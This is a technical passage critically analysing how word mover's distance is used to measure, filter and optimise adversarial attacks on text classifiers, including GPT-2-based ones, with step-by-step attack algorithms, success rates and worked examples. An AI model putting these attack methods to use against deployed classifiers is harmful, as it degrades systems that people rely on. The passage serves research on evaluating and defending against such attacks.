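The change rate is two and a half times as high in the last row as in the first, and WMD rises almost in proportion, so the distance per changed word stays between 6.3 and 7.2. This measure hardly distinguishes the examples, even though "offers shares" at least fits a story about a company's dividend, while "TahitiNut" makes no sense in a film review.

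Across the nine examples in the paper, the distance per changed word varies from about 3.3 to 8.2, but WMD still depends mostly on how many words are changed. Gong and colleagues also note that WMD follows the share of words changed. High-dimensional embeddings make this likely, because most pairs of words are about equally far apart, as Werner and Laber found for word2vec. An attack that ignores meaning when choosing replacements will mostly pick words at that typical distance.

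Wang and colleagues object that counting changed words treats a synonym and an antonym alike. WMD was meant to improve on this, but if every replacement lies about 6 or 7 units from the original word, WMD also treats synonyms and antonyms nearly alike.

### The review that went from 4/10 to 7/10

The film review whose score the attack raised from "4/10" to "7/10" has the lowest WMD of the nine texts, 0.0089. It is the best of them by WMD alone, but it most clearly fails as an adversarial text. The attack changed the reviewer's rating, so a classifier can reasonably call the review positive.

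WMD is small here because embeddings record the contexts in which words appear. Scores out of ten appear in the same places in similar reviews, so their vectors lie close together whatever the number is. Ordinary words with opposite meanings can also lie close together. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) found in *TEXTBUGGER* that in some embeddings, including word2vec, "better" is the nearest neighbour of "worst". They chose their own replacements from the five nearest neighbours in GloVe and wrote that this guarantees a similar meaning. It doesn't seem to, since Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, cite earlier work showing that embeddings such as GloVe place "cheap" and "pricey" close together. Gong and colleagues also used GloVe when their attack changed "4/10" to "7/10".

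A gradient attack on a sentiment classifier is especially likely to find such pairs. If the classifier labels a review negative, the gradient points towards vectors that it scores as more positive. The halfway condition is easiest to meet for a word that is close by and lies in that direction. A higher rating meets both requirements, and so does a nearby word of the opposite sentiment. These replacements need the least noise and add the least WMD, but they are also the most likely to change the sentiment a reader sees in the review. The failure in one example out of nine therefore can't be dismissed as chance.

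### Whether the paper shows that the distance tracks quality

Gong and colleagues say in their abstract that they show empirically that WMD is closely related to the quality of adversarial texts. Their evidence is a set of scored examples. They report no reader ratings and no correlation between WMD and any other measure of quality. In the examples, texts with a low WMD have few changes, but the change rate already measures that.

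A proper test would have people rate the quality of a large sample of the altered texts and label each one, then check whether WMD predicts their judgements better than the change rate does. Comparing texts with the same number of changed words would help, because only the distance the words moved would then distinguish them. Nine texts are not enough to prove the claim, especially when the one with the best score also has a changed rating.

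Gong's slides, dated three months after the paper, list finding an appropriate quality measure for texts as the first item under "next step", with language model scores and WMD as candidates. To show why quality is hard to measure, Gong compares "Much to learn, you still have" with "You still have much to learn". The two sentences contain the same six words, so the WMD between them is zero, ignoring capitals and punctuation. A language model score depends on how probable a sequence of words is, so it could reflect the odd word order.

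Gong and colleagues posted the paper on 22 January 2018 and withdrew it two days later, noting that it "lacks some crucial details" and that a full version would follow. The preprint listing shows no later version. In *On the Machine Illusion*, the dissertation that grew out of the proposal, Gong (2019) still describes the resulting texts as high-quality but concedes that the method does not explicitly control semantics and syntax.

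### Later tests and criticism

Other researchers still used the method as a baseline after the withdrawal. Li and colleagues implemented the sign method and DeepFool, each followed by nearest-neighbour rounding, and compared them with their own attack, TextBugger. The table gives the success rates on IMDB reviews, with the share of words changed in brackets. An LSTM is a network that reads a text one word at a time.

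| Target model | Sign method | DeepFool | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 41.1% (8.7%) | 30.0% (5.8%) | 95.2% (4.9%) |
| Convolutional network | 36.2% (10.6%) | 23.9% (2.7%) | 90.5% (4.2%) |
| LSTM | 31.5% (9.0%) | 26.3% (3.6%) | 86.7% (6.9%) |

The gradient does help. Changing 10% of the words at random fooled the convolutional network only 1.3% of the time, while the sign method fooled it 36.2% of the time with about as many changes. The 36.2% is consistent with the results of Gong and colleagues, since it falls between the 27% and 98% of flips that survived rounding at their two noise settings. A different choice of noise could have raised or lowered the baseline a lot.

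TextBugger uses the gradient only to decide which words matter. It then tries real replacements for one word at a time, keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and stops when the label changes. Rounding can't undo these choices, because each replacement was tested by running the classifier on the actual text. TextBugger may also misspell words, for example by writing a zero for the letter "o", which often produces a word outside the classifier's vocabulary. Some of its advantage probably comes from this extra freedom. Li and colleagues did not compare the quality of the texts because, they said, the baselines succeeded too rarely. Their results are therefore evidence about how well the method of Gong and colleagues works, but not about how its output reads.

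IMDB reviews average about 216 words, so on the convolutional network's test set the sign method changed about 23 words per review and DeepFool about 6. The three examples in Gong's slides have change rates between 0.5% and 1.25%. If the reimplementation is faithful, those examples were altered much less than the sign method's usual output. At 3.3 to 8.2 units per changed word, the sign method's change rate of 10.6% would give a WMD of roughly 0.35 to 0.87, at least ten times that of the "TahitiNut" review.

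Xu and colleagues criticise the method more harshly, writing that it replaces all tokens with their nearest neighbours and produces "word-salad outputs". They left it out of their benchmark, and their description doesn't match the printed examples, in which nearly all words survive. If a word's vector moves less than half the distance to the nearest other word, its nearest neighbour is still the original word. They also say that the method treats all words as equally vulnerable, which is true of the sign method wherever the gradient isn't zero.

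Their remedy is to replace words one at a time, in order of vulnerability, until the label changes. This limits the number of replacements but doesn't make each one sensible. Their example of this approach is TYC, an attack by Tsai and colleagues, which their benchmark includes. On Yelp reviews, with each attack tuned to bring an LSTM classifier down to about 75% accuracy, TYC scored 41.2 out of 100 for overlap with the original wording, while TextFooler scored 88.5. TYC rewrote "unresonable and hard to deal with!" as "homeschoolers and tantrumming to marker with!".

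Xu and colleagues also noticed that the sign method and DeepFool tend to attack in one direction, for instance turning many positive reviews negative but few negative ones positive. An accuracy figure for a whole collection, such as the 0.6770 on IMDB, can hide such an imbalance.

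## Word mover's distance as a filter on replacements

Gong and colleagues computed WMD only after their attack finished, whereas a filter uses it beforehand to keep bad replacements out of the text. The main example is *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, which Qi Lei presented at the 2019 SysML conference. Lei and colleagues generate paraphrases, discard those too far from the original, and search the rest for a combination that fools the classifier.

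### The attack step by step

The attacker picks a wrong label and tries to raise its probability to 0.7, at which point the attack stops.

1. Paraphrase the sentences. A pretrained network proposes rewordings, and the attack keeps at most 15 per sentence, all within a WMD threshold $\delta_s$ of the original.
2. Swap sentences greedily. The attack tries the surviving paraphrases, keeps the one that raises the probability most, and repeats. It may paraphrase up to 20% of the sentences in a news story or review, and 60% in an email.
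3. List replacement words. If the probability is still below 0.7, the attack looks up as many as 15 neighbours for each word in a set of embeddings designed for finding paraphrases. Each must lie within a threshold $\delta_w$ of the old word. It must also satisfy $|\ln P(x) - \ln P(x')| \le \delta$, where $P$ is the probability that a language model gives to the text.
4. Choose positions by gradient size. The attack computes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each word's embedding and takes the five words with the longest gradients.
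5. Try the combinations of replacements for those five words and keep the best. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the probability reaches 0.7 or the attack has replaced 20% of the words.

The sentence stage doesn't use gradients, because a paraphrase often changes the number of words, so the old gradient no longer lines up with the new word positions.

In one example, a single paraphrase changed an LSTM's classification of a review of a dog groomer from 100% positive to 100% negative. The reviewer had written that the pricing was also "cheaper than some of the big name conglomerates out there". The attack changed this sentence to "The price is cheaper than some of the big names below". A reader would still call the review positive, although "below" makes little sense.

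The language-model bound is loose. With $\delta = 2$, the setting for news and reviews, one replacement can make the text about 7.4 times less probable. The attack checks each replacement separately, so several together can far exceed the bound. For emails, Lei and colleagues dropped the bound because corrupted words made the language model ineffective.

### From words and sentences to documents

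If each text consists of one word, that word carries all the weight, so there is only one possible transport plan and WMD is the distance between the two embeddings, $\|x_i - x_j\|$. Unlike the sentence filter, the word filter therefore doesn't need to optimise a transport plan. It is an ordinary limit on embedding distance, like the one in *TextAttack*, and it also admits antonyms whose embeddings lie close together.

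Limiting each sentence can also limit the whole document. Let $a_s$ be the share of the document's words that belong to sentence $s$. The document's word weights are the average of its sentences' word weights, with each sentence counted in proportion to $a_s$. If every paraphrase has the same length as its original, these shares don't change. Take the cheapest plan $T^{(s)}$ for each sentence and combine them into $\sum_s a_s T^{(s)}$. This plan sends out exactly the weights of the original document and delivers exactly those of the altered one, so it is valid, and the cheapest plan cannot cost more:

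$$\text{WMD}(x, x') \;\le\; \sum_s a_s\, \text{WMD}(s, s') \;\le\; \delta_s.$$

This property is called convexity. Unchanged sentences add nothing to the sum, so if the paraphrased sentences contain a fifth of the words, the bound falls to $\delta_s/5$. Replacing a fifth of the words afterwards adds at most $\delta_w/5$, by identity matching and the triangle inequality.

A limit on word mover's distance for a whole document can still allow a large change to one sentence. Suppose an attack replaces all ten words of one sentence in a 200-word review with words 6 units away. The distance for the document is at most 0.3, because the change is averaged over all 200 words, but the distance for the sentence may be 6. Applying a limit to each sentence can therefore reject changes that a document limit would allow.

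The bound fails when lengths change. For example, suppose a review consists of "Great acting" and "Terrible plot", and an attack changes the first sentence to "Great acting, great acting". Both sentences have a WMD of zero, because the first keeps the same word proportions and the second is unchanged. But the first sentence's share of the document has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, so a sixth of the total weight must move from "terrible" and "plot" to "great" and "acting". If all four words are a distance $D$ apart, the document's WMD is $D/6$.

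The bound needs an extra term for this shift between sentences. If $a'_s$ are the new shares and $D$ is the largest distance between two words of the altered document, then

$$\text{WMD}(x, x') \;\le\; \sum_s a_s\, \text{WMD}(s, s') \;+\; \frac{D}{2}\sum_s |a_s - a'_s|.$$

The extra term is often small. For example, the groomer paraphrase shortens a sentence from 14 words to 11 in a review of just over 200 words, which shifts slightly more than 1% of the weight.

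### What the threshold of 0.75 measured

Lei and colleagues set both $\delta_s$ and $\delta_w$ to 0.75, which their algorithm treats as a maximum distance. But in a footnote they describe 0.75 as a "WMD similarity" from spaCy, a Python library for processing text. The same footnote appears in the anonymous conference submission, *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*. On their similarity scale, 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, so 0.75 has to be a minimum. Applying the printed inequality to this similarity would keep the paraphrases least similar to the original and discard the most similar ones.

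It is also unclear whether the similarity was WMD. According to the reference page for spaCy's *Doc*, the default similarity between two texts is the cosine of their average word vectors. Users can substitute their own measure, and source{d}'s *wmd-relax* add-on makes the same command compute WMD. But the add-on gives closer texts lower scores, so the scale in the footnote fits the default cosine better. Lei and colleagues may have converted WMD to a similarity themselves, but they give no formula.

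For single words, it may matter little whether the filter uses cosine similarity or distance. If the vectors have length one, a cosine of at least 0.75 means a distance of at most 0.71, which is close to a distance limit of 0.75.

For sentences it can matter more. Take a ten-word sentence, again with vectors of length one, and suppose that any two different words have a cosine similarity of 0.1. They are then 1.34 apart, a typical distance in the word2vec plot by Werner and Laber. Now replace five of the ten words with unrelated ones. The cosine between the two average vectors is

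$$\frac{5 + 95 \times 0.1}{10 + 90 \times 0.1} = \frac{14.5}{19} \approx 0.76,$$

so the new sentence passes. Its WMD is $0.5 \times 1.34 = 0.67$, so it would also pass a maximum distance of 0.75. But if the similarity was $1/(1+\text{WMD})$, a common way to turn a distance into a similarity, a score of 0.75 allows a WMD of only 0.33. The filter would then let through two unrelated words out of ten, but not three.

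The document bound also depends on the answer. The cosine between average vectors, like the centroid distance, misses movements that cancel out, so limiting it gives no comparable limit on WMD.

### Choosing among the replacements

A 200-word review with 15 candidates per word has about $10^{89}$ versions with exactly 40 words changed. To state the search problem, let $l_i = 0$ if word $i$ stays and otherwise let $l_i$ be the number of its replacement. Write $T_l(x)$ for the resulting text and $C$ for the classifier's output for the target label. With at most $m$ changes, the attacker wants

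$$\max_{\|l\|_0 \le m} C(T_l(x)),$$

where $\|l\|_0$ counts the changed words. Lei and colleagues rewrite this as a choice of a set $S$ of positions. Their set function $f(S)$ is the highest output the attacker can reach by changing only words in $S$, and the task is to maximise $f(S)$ over sets of at most $m$ positions. Adding a position never lowers $f$, because the attacker can leave that word alone.

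They prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. The proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ add up to a target $t$. A small construction illustrates the connection. Give each word one replacement, let $v_i$ be 1 if the attacker uses it and 0 otherwise, and let the classifier compute

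$$C(v) = \lambda \sum_i \left(v_i - \tfrac12\right)^2 - \Big(\sum_i a_i v_i - t\Big)^2.$$

The first term is always $\lambda n/4$, so the output reaches that value only if the chosen numbers add up to $t$. Finding the best text therefore solves subset sum. If $\lambda$ is at least $\sum_i a_i^2$, $C$ is convex, so the problem is hard even for some convex classifiers.

A linear approximation avoids the difficulty by using the gradient to assign each replacement a fixed contribution to the change in the classifier's output. The attacker can then choose the $m$ replacements with the largest contributions. Lei and colleagues interpret the attack of Gong and colleagues in this way, but object that even synonyms can be too far apart in the embedding space for a gradient to predict the effect of swapping them.

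Submodularity is a weaker assumption, namely that returns diminish. If $X$ is contained in $Y$, and $e$ is a position outside $Y$, then

$$f(X \cup \{e\}) - f(X) \;\ge\; f(Y \cup \{e\}) - f(Y).$$

Changing another word may still help after many changes, but no more than it would have helped earlier.

If $f$ is submodular, greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest rise in $f$ that $m$ changes can produce. The search starts with no changes and repeatedly adds the position that raises $f$ most. Suppose the best set of $m$ positions would raise $f$ by a further $G$ above its current value. Because returns diminish, the separate gains from those positions add up to at least $G$, so one of them must gain at least $G/m$. The greedy choice gains at least as much, so each step closes at least $1/m$ of the remaining gap. After $m$ steps, at most $(1 - 1/m)^m$ of the original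 gap remains, which is less than $1/e$.

*Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that this guarantee holds however many elements there are to choose from. But the attack can still fail. If the target label's probability starts near zero and the best replacements would raise it to 0.75, greedy search is only guaranteed to raise it to 0.47, which isn't enough to flip a two-label classifier.

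### When the guarantee applies

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network in which each filter, or pattern detector, scans windows of words and passes on only its strongest response. The theorem requires that the windows don't overlap, that no output weight is negative, and that the network has no dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, or softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. It also requires that permitted replacements not lower any filter's response, whereas a real synonym will usually lower some and raise others.

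These conditions are still not sufficient. Suppose a filter adds up two numbers, one for each word in a two-word window, and its strongest response is currently 1, from some other window. In the window under attack, both words contribute 0, and each has a replacement that contributes 1. Either replacement alone only ties the strongest response, so $f$ doesn't change. Both together raise the window's response to 2, so the second replacement adds more to $f$ than the first, and returns increase.

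Having several candidates for one word causes a separate problem, even if every window contains a single word. Suppose the output is the number of filters activated. One candidate for word 1 activates filters $a$, $b$ and $c$, and another activates $d$ and $e$. Word 2 can activate only $a$, and word 3 only $b$. Changing word 1 alone gives 3, and also changing either word 2 or word 3 still gives 3. Changing all three gives 4, because the best candidate for word 1 is then the one that activates $d$ and $e$. The theorem holds if each window has one word and each word has one candidate, but the experiments used a convolutional network with three-word windows and allowed up to 15 candidates per word.

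The other theorem covers a recurrent network, the type that includes the LSTM, which updates a hidden state after each word. Here the state is a single number,

$$h_t = \phi(w h_{t-1} + \mathbf{m} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{t-1} + b),$$

where $\mathbf{v}_{t-1}$ is a word's embedding, and the output is a multiple $y$ of the final state. The weights $w$ and $y$ must be positive, and $\phi$ must be non-decreasing and concave, so that it flattens as its input grows. A replacement early in the text pushes the state up to where $\phi$ is flatter, and a later replacement then has less effect. Common choices of $\phi$ don't meet this condition everywhere. ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, is convex, and the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh are concave only for positive inputs. The LSTM in the experiments had 512 hidden units instead of one.

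Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, found a counterexample in a real classifier, BERT trained on IMDB reviews. Substituting "get" raised the probability of the negative label by 2.92 millionths on its own, but by 4.77 millionths when "cinema" was also in the text. The gain also grew on the logarithmic scale, from 0.113 to 0.165. At such low probabilities that scale closely follows the raw scores, so softmax isn't the only cause.

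Liu and colleagues therefore also let the search undo a replacement or swap it for another. This local search consistently succeeded more often than plain greedy search, which can only add replacements. They prove a bound for local search that doesn't require $f$ to be submodular, though the bound weakens as $f$ gets further from submodularity.

Lei and colleagues' word search isn't the plain greedy method either. It picks positions by gradient size rather than actual gain, so the 63% guarantee would not apply even if $f$ were submodular.

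### How well the attack works

Lei and colleagues tested the attack on real and fake news, spam and non-spam emails, and Yelp reviews. The table gives classifier accuracy under their full attack and under their reimplementation of a greedy word attack by Kuleshov and colleagues, which used the same candidate words.

| Texts | Classifier | No attack | Sentences, then up to 20% of words | Greedy, up to 50% of words |
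|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Convolutional | 93.1% | 35.4% | 70.5% |
| News | LSTM | 93.3% | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| Emails | Convolutional | 99.1% | 48.6% | 63.5% |
| Emails | LSTM | 99.7% | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| Yelp | Convolutional | 93.6% | 23.1% | 41.2% |
| Yelp | LSTM | 96.4% | 30.0% | 29.2% |

The full attack did more damage in five of the six cases, even though it was allowed to replace fewer words. But that limit doesn't count words changed by paraphrasing, so the total change may exceed 20%. On Yelp, replacing 10% of the words fooled the LSTM on about 5% of reviews, but the success rate rose to almost 60% when the attack first paraphrased 60% of the sentences.

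Another experiment attacked the convolutional network without sentence paraphrasing. It compared three ways of searching the same candidate words, with up to 20% of the text's words replaced. The slides for *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* give the times in seconds.

| Search method | News | Emails | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one word at a time | 28.4% in 1.46 s | 24.9% in 0.33 s | 45.0% in 0.21 s |
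| Linear approximation | 12.8% in 0.21 s | 3.4% in 0.05 s | 9.1% in 0.03 s |
| Gradient-guided, five words at a time | 45.4% in 0.31 s | 45.3% in 0.09 s | 55.9% in 0.05 s |

The gradient-guided search was the most successful and took about a quarter as long as the greedy search. The linear approximation row is the comparison with Gong and colleagues, but that version uses the filtered candidates and no rounding, so its results don't measure their original attack.

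Part of the advantage may come from dropout, which affected 5% of the network's units. Lei and colleagues suggest that dropout noise can hide the effect of one replacement, while the effect of five at once is easier to detect. This implies that dropout was active during the attack. Dropout is normally switched off after training, so the advantage might be smaller in ordinary use.

The times also don't fit the algorithm as printed. With 15 candidates for each of five words, plus the option of leaving each word alone, one step would test $16^5$ texts, or more than a million. A program that finishes in 0.05 seconds must have tested far fewer. Either the filters left only a few candidates per word or the code skips some combinations.

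### Whether the filter preserved the meaning

Lei and colleagues asked five people to label 60 texts, half of them adversarial, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely a human was to have written each one. They took a majority vote on the labels and averaged the ratings.

| Texts | Correct labels, original | Correct labels, adversarial | Human-written rating, original | Human-written rating, adversarial |
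|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 70% | 50% | 3.06 | 3.13 |
| Emails | 80% | 80% | 3.23 | 3.10 |
| Yelp | 100% | 100% | 1.93 | 2.10 |

They conclude that the altered texts are coherent and faithful to the originals, but the study is too small to show this. If the 60 texts divide evenly, each group has only ten. Even if a quarter of all adversarial Yelp texts had lost their label, judges would still label ten out of ten correctly about 6% of the time. On news, the judges labelled the altered texts no better than chance, though they also struggled with the originals. The ratings are hard to interpret too, since the genuine Yelp reviews scored only 1.93 out of 5 for seeming human.

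Neither task tested whether the two versions meant the same thing. An email can remain obviously legitimate after its content changes. In one example on Lei's slides, "I can build" disk images becomes "you are able to build" them, which changes who can do it.

Adversarial training gives some indirect evidence that the replacements didn't change the correct labels. Lei and colleagues generated adversarial versions of 20% of the training texts, gave them the original labels, and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy on unaltered test texts rose slightly in five of six cases. If most of the labels had been wrong for the altered texts, accuracy would probably have fallen. Accuracy under attack improved in all six cases, for example from 30.0% to 46.7% for the LSTM on Yelp.

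None of these experiments isolates the effect of the distance filter. Lei and colleagues varied how many sentences and words the attack could change, but report no run without the filter or with a threshold other than 0.75. Running the attack at several thresholds, and having people judge whether the meaning is preserved, could show how many bad paraphrases the filter removes and how many successful attacks it prevents. Stricter constraints can prevent many attacks from succeeding, as Morris and colleagues found when they tightened TextFooler's thresholds and added a grammar check.

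## Word mover's distance as the quantity an attack minimises

Instead of only filtering out distant replacements, an attack can look for the closest ones that work. For WMD, as Gong and colleagues suggested, this amounts to solving

$$\min_{x'} \; \text{WMD}(x, x') + c\,A(x'),$$

where $A$ is an adversarial loss that falls as the classifier comes closer to a mistake. With two labels, let $s(x')$ be a score that is positive as long as the classifier gives the original label. A simple choice is then $A(x') = \max(0, s(x'))$, which reaches zero when the label flips. The constant $c$ multiplies the loss here, whereas Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the distance, so a larger $c$ now makes the attack more aggressive.

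To use gradients, the attack lets the altered text's embeddings move freely and turns them back into words later. Let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the embeddings of the original words, which stay fixed, and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ those of the altered text, which start at the same values. Each embedding has weight $1/n$.

Moving a word changes the costs in the linear programme but leaves the constraints alone. A linear programme always has an optimal solution among a finite number of corner plans. If one corner $T^*$ is cheaper than all the others, it is still the cheapest after any small enough movement. Near that point, WMD is simply the cost of the fixed plan $T^*$, and its gradient is

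$$\nabla_{v_j} \text{WMD} = \sum_i T^*_{ij} \, \frac{v_j - u_i}{\|v_j - u_i\|}.$$

When the attack minimises WMD, each original word that sends weight to position $j$ pulls $v_j$ towards itself with a strength equal to that weight. The weights arriving at a position add up to $1/n$, so the combined pull is never stronger than $1/n$, however far the word has moved.

The gradient can jump where two transport plans are both optimal. For example, with the plane embeddings used earlier, if the vectors of "film" and "was" in "the film was good" slide towards each other until they have swapped places, WMD rises from 0 to 0.5 at the halfway point, where each vector is 1 unit from its starting point. The optimal plan then switches, the gradient reverses, and WMD falls back to 0, because the result is a reordering of the original. WMD is therefore not convex in the word vectors, so a gradient search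 can get stuck.

### Why the attack changes few words

Let $r_i = v_i - u_i$ be the displacement of word $i$. As long as identity matching is optimal, which it is near the original text, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|r_i\| + c\,A.$$

Statisticians call a sum of unsquared lengths like this a group-lasso penalty. It tends to set whole groups of numbers to exactly zero, and here each group is the displacement of one word.

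To see why, write $g_i$ for the gradient of $A$ with respect to $v_i$, and give word $i$ a small displacement. The objective changes by about $\|r_i\|/n + c\,g_i \cdot r_i$. The best direction is straight against $g_i$, and the change is then

$$\left(\frac{1}{n} - c\,\|g_i\|\right)\|r_i\|.$$

This is negative only if $c\,\|g_i\| > 1/n$. A word whose gradient is below that threshold does not move. If the lengths were squared, every word with a nonzero gradient would move, because the minimum of $\|r_i\|^2/n + c\,g_i \cdot r_i$ is at $r_i = -\tfrac{1}{2}nc\,g_i$.

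The norm has no gradient at $r_i = 0$, so the usual algorithm treats the two parts of the objective separately. It first takes a step of size $\eta$ on the loss alone, to $y_i = r_i - \eta c\,g_i$, and then shrinks the result:

$$r_i \leftarrow \max\left(0, \; 1 - \frac{\eta}{n\,\|y_i\|}\right) y_i.$$

This shortens each displacement by $\eta/n$, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that. The table applies this to "the film was good" with invented gradients, $c = 0.4$ and $\eta = 1$, so the threshold $\eta/n$ is $1/4$.

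| Word | Length of gradient | Times $c$ | Moved after one step | Moved after two steps | Moved with squared lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| film | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| was | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| good | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.60 |

Only "good" moves, by 0.55 per step while its gradient stays the same. "Film" would start to move if $c$ rose above 0.5. An attacker who raises $c$ gradually therefore makes the words move one after another, starting with the one that influences the classifier most.

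The penalty is much better at limiting how many words change than how badly each one changes. Moving one word 6 units adds the same penalty as moving six words 1 unit each. In a sentiment classifier, the word with the largest gradient is also likely to express the sentiment, as "good" does here.

### Two attacks with this penalty

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, attacked translation and summarisation models using the group-lasso penalty, which is the sum of the displacement lengths, or $n$ times their mean. They rejected the squared length because penalising it would perturb almost every input word. After each step, they moved every vector to a real word.

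One of their goals was a summary that differs from the original summary at every position. On news sentences of about 30 words from the Gigaword collection, they achieved this 86.0% of the time by changing 2.17 words on average. Forcing one chosen keyword into the summary took 2.04 changes and worked 99.8% of the time. With three keywords, it took 8.86 changes and worked only 43.0% of the time.

The attack changes few words, but some replacements are terrible. In one example, "asia 's leaders" becomes "lynn 's leaders". In another, "jean-sebastien" replaces "ordered" in a sentence about a president who has ordered most of his army units back to their barracks. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the meaning was preserved with an automatic sentiment tool, which gave only 2.2% of 500 altered sentences a different sentiment. This is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved, because replacing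 "asia" with "lynn" changes the meaning without affecting the sentiment.

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, applied the same penalty to classifiers. They minimise

$$-L(x', y) + \frac{a}{n}\sum_i \|r_i\|,$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss on the correct label and $a$ is 10, 8, 5 or 2. Dividing by $a$ gives the mean displacement plus $1/a$ times an adversarial loss. This is the WMD objective under identity matching, with $c$ equal to 0.1, 0.125, 0.2 or 0.5, although they introduce the penalty only as a way to change few words. The distances are between GPT-2's own embeddings of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

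The attack starts with the strictest setting and relaxes it only if it fails. In a text of 43 tokens, the average length in the news collection, a token's gradient has to be longer than 0.23 at the first setting but only 0.047 at the last. The attack takes ordinary gradient steps without the shrinkage rule, so the steps don't reduce small displacements to exactly zero. Most of these displacements disappear when each vector is moved to the token with the most similar direction.

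The attack cut the accuracy of fine-tuned GPT-2 classifiers from 94.8% to 0.4% on news topics and from 97.8% to 1.8% on Yelp reviews. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 3.0% or 1.3%, depending on which sentence the attack altered. Similarity to the original, measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, averaged between 0.82 and 0.87. But Sadrizadeh and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if similarity fell below a threshold, which helps keep that average high.

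The three printed examples are not equally convincing. One changes a restaurant's food score from 0 to 1, but a reader would still call the review negative because it includes advice to go elsewhere for a tasty meal. Another replaces "Linux" with "PC" in a story about Motorola, which changes the facts but probably not the topic. The MNLI example is less convincing. The premise describes an amphitheatre that stages rock concerts, and the attack changes the claim that "Most rock concerts" take place there to "Many". The model's answer changes from "neutral" to "entailment", and the new answer may be right, because the altered claim is much easier to infer from the premise.

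A limited search found no published attack on text that uses exact WMD as its loss. The attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues comes closest. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* uses WMD as a constraint, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) mentions it as a measure of the quality of replacements. For attacks that only replace a few words, exact WMD would mostly let the attack reorder words without increasing the distance, which would hardly improve quality.

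### Sinkhorn smoothing

When an attack moves many words a long way or changes the length of the text, identity matching no longer gives the distance. The attack then has to solve a transport problem at every step, and the gradient jumps whenever the plan changes. Sinkhorn smoothing avoids the jumps by adding a term to the cost:

$$W_\varepsilon(x, x') = \min_{T} \; \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\|u_i - v_j\| \; + \; \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} \log \frac{T_{ij}}{d_i d'_j}.$$

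The constraints on $T$ are unchanged. The new term is zero when every word spreads its weight over the whole of the other text and positive for any other plan, so it favours plans that spread weight out. A larger $\varepsilon$ means more smoothing.

Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the best plan has the form $T_{ij} = a_i K_{ij} b_j$, with $K_{ij} = d_i d'_j e^{-\|u_i - v_j\|/\varepsilon}$. We can find $a_i$ and $b_j$ by starting with every $b_j$ equal to 1, choosing the $a_i$ so that each row of $T$ has the right total, then choosing the $b_j$ so that each column does, and repeating these two steps until the row and column totals are all right.

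The best plan is now always unique and changes smoothly as the words move. The gradient formula stays the same, with the smoothed plan in place of $T^*$, so the attack doesn't need to differentiate through the rescaling steps. *Approximation and computation of the geodesic Sinkhorn distance* (2026) uses the same shortcut, taking the gradient directly from the solution of the dual problem.

With smoothing, a text is no longer at distance zero from itself. For example, when a text of two words whose embeddings are 2 units apart is compared with an identical copy at $\varepsilon = 1$, the smoothed plan keeps 88% of each word's weight in place and sends 12% to the other word. The transport cost is 0.24 and the extra term adds 0.33, for a total of 0.57. As smoothing increases, the total approaches 1, the average distance over all pairs of words. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025)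 gives this limit for the general case and points out that it is not a distance.

A constant error would not matter to an attack that only minimises, but this error depends on where the words are. *Debiased Sinkhorn barycenters* (2020) shows that this form of smoothing has a shrinking bias when used to average bell curves. Something similar can happen to a text. Suppose it has $n$ different words, all a distance $D$ apart. Each moving word is held in place by its own original and pulled inwards by all the others, and the inward pull is stronger if

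$$e^{-D/\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{\frac{n(n-1)}{2}} > 1.$$

For 200 words 1.3 apart, a typical distance in Werner and Laber's word2vec plot, this happens once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.26. Minimising the smoothed cost then pulls every word towards the middle of the text, even without a classifier to fool.

The standard correction subtracts the distance of each text from itself. In *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (2018), the corrected quantity is

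$$S_\varepsilon(x, x') = W_\varepsilon(x, x') - \tfrac{1}{2} W_\varepsilon(x, x) - \tfrac{1}{2} W_\varepsilon(x', x').$$

It is zero when the two texts are the same, and it approaches exact WMD as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. *Debiaser Beware* (2022) adds that it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. For texts, this means equal word weights, so reordering a text's words leaves the distance at zero.

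The correction also restores the threshold for moving a word. If no word repeats, the inward pulls cancel near the original text, which leaves $S_\varepsilon \approx \sum_j T_{jj}\|r_j\|$, where $T_{jj}$ is the weight that word $j$ keeps in place. This is again a group-lasso penalty, but a weaker one, because $T_{jj} < 1/n$. In the 200-word example with $\varepsilon = 0.26$, $T_{jj}$ is about two-fifths of $1/n$. More smoothing therefore lets the attack change more words.

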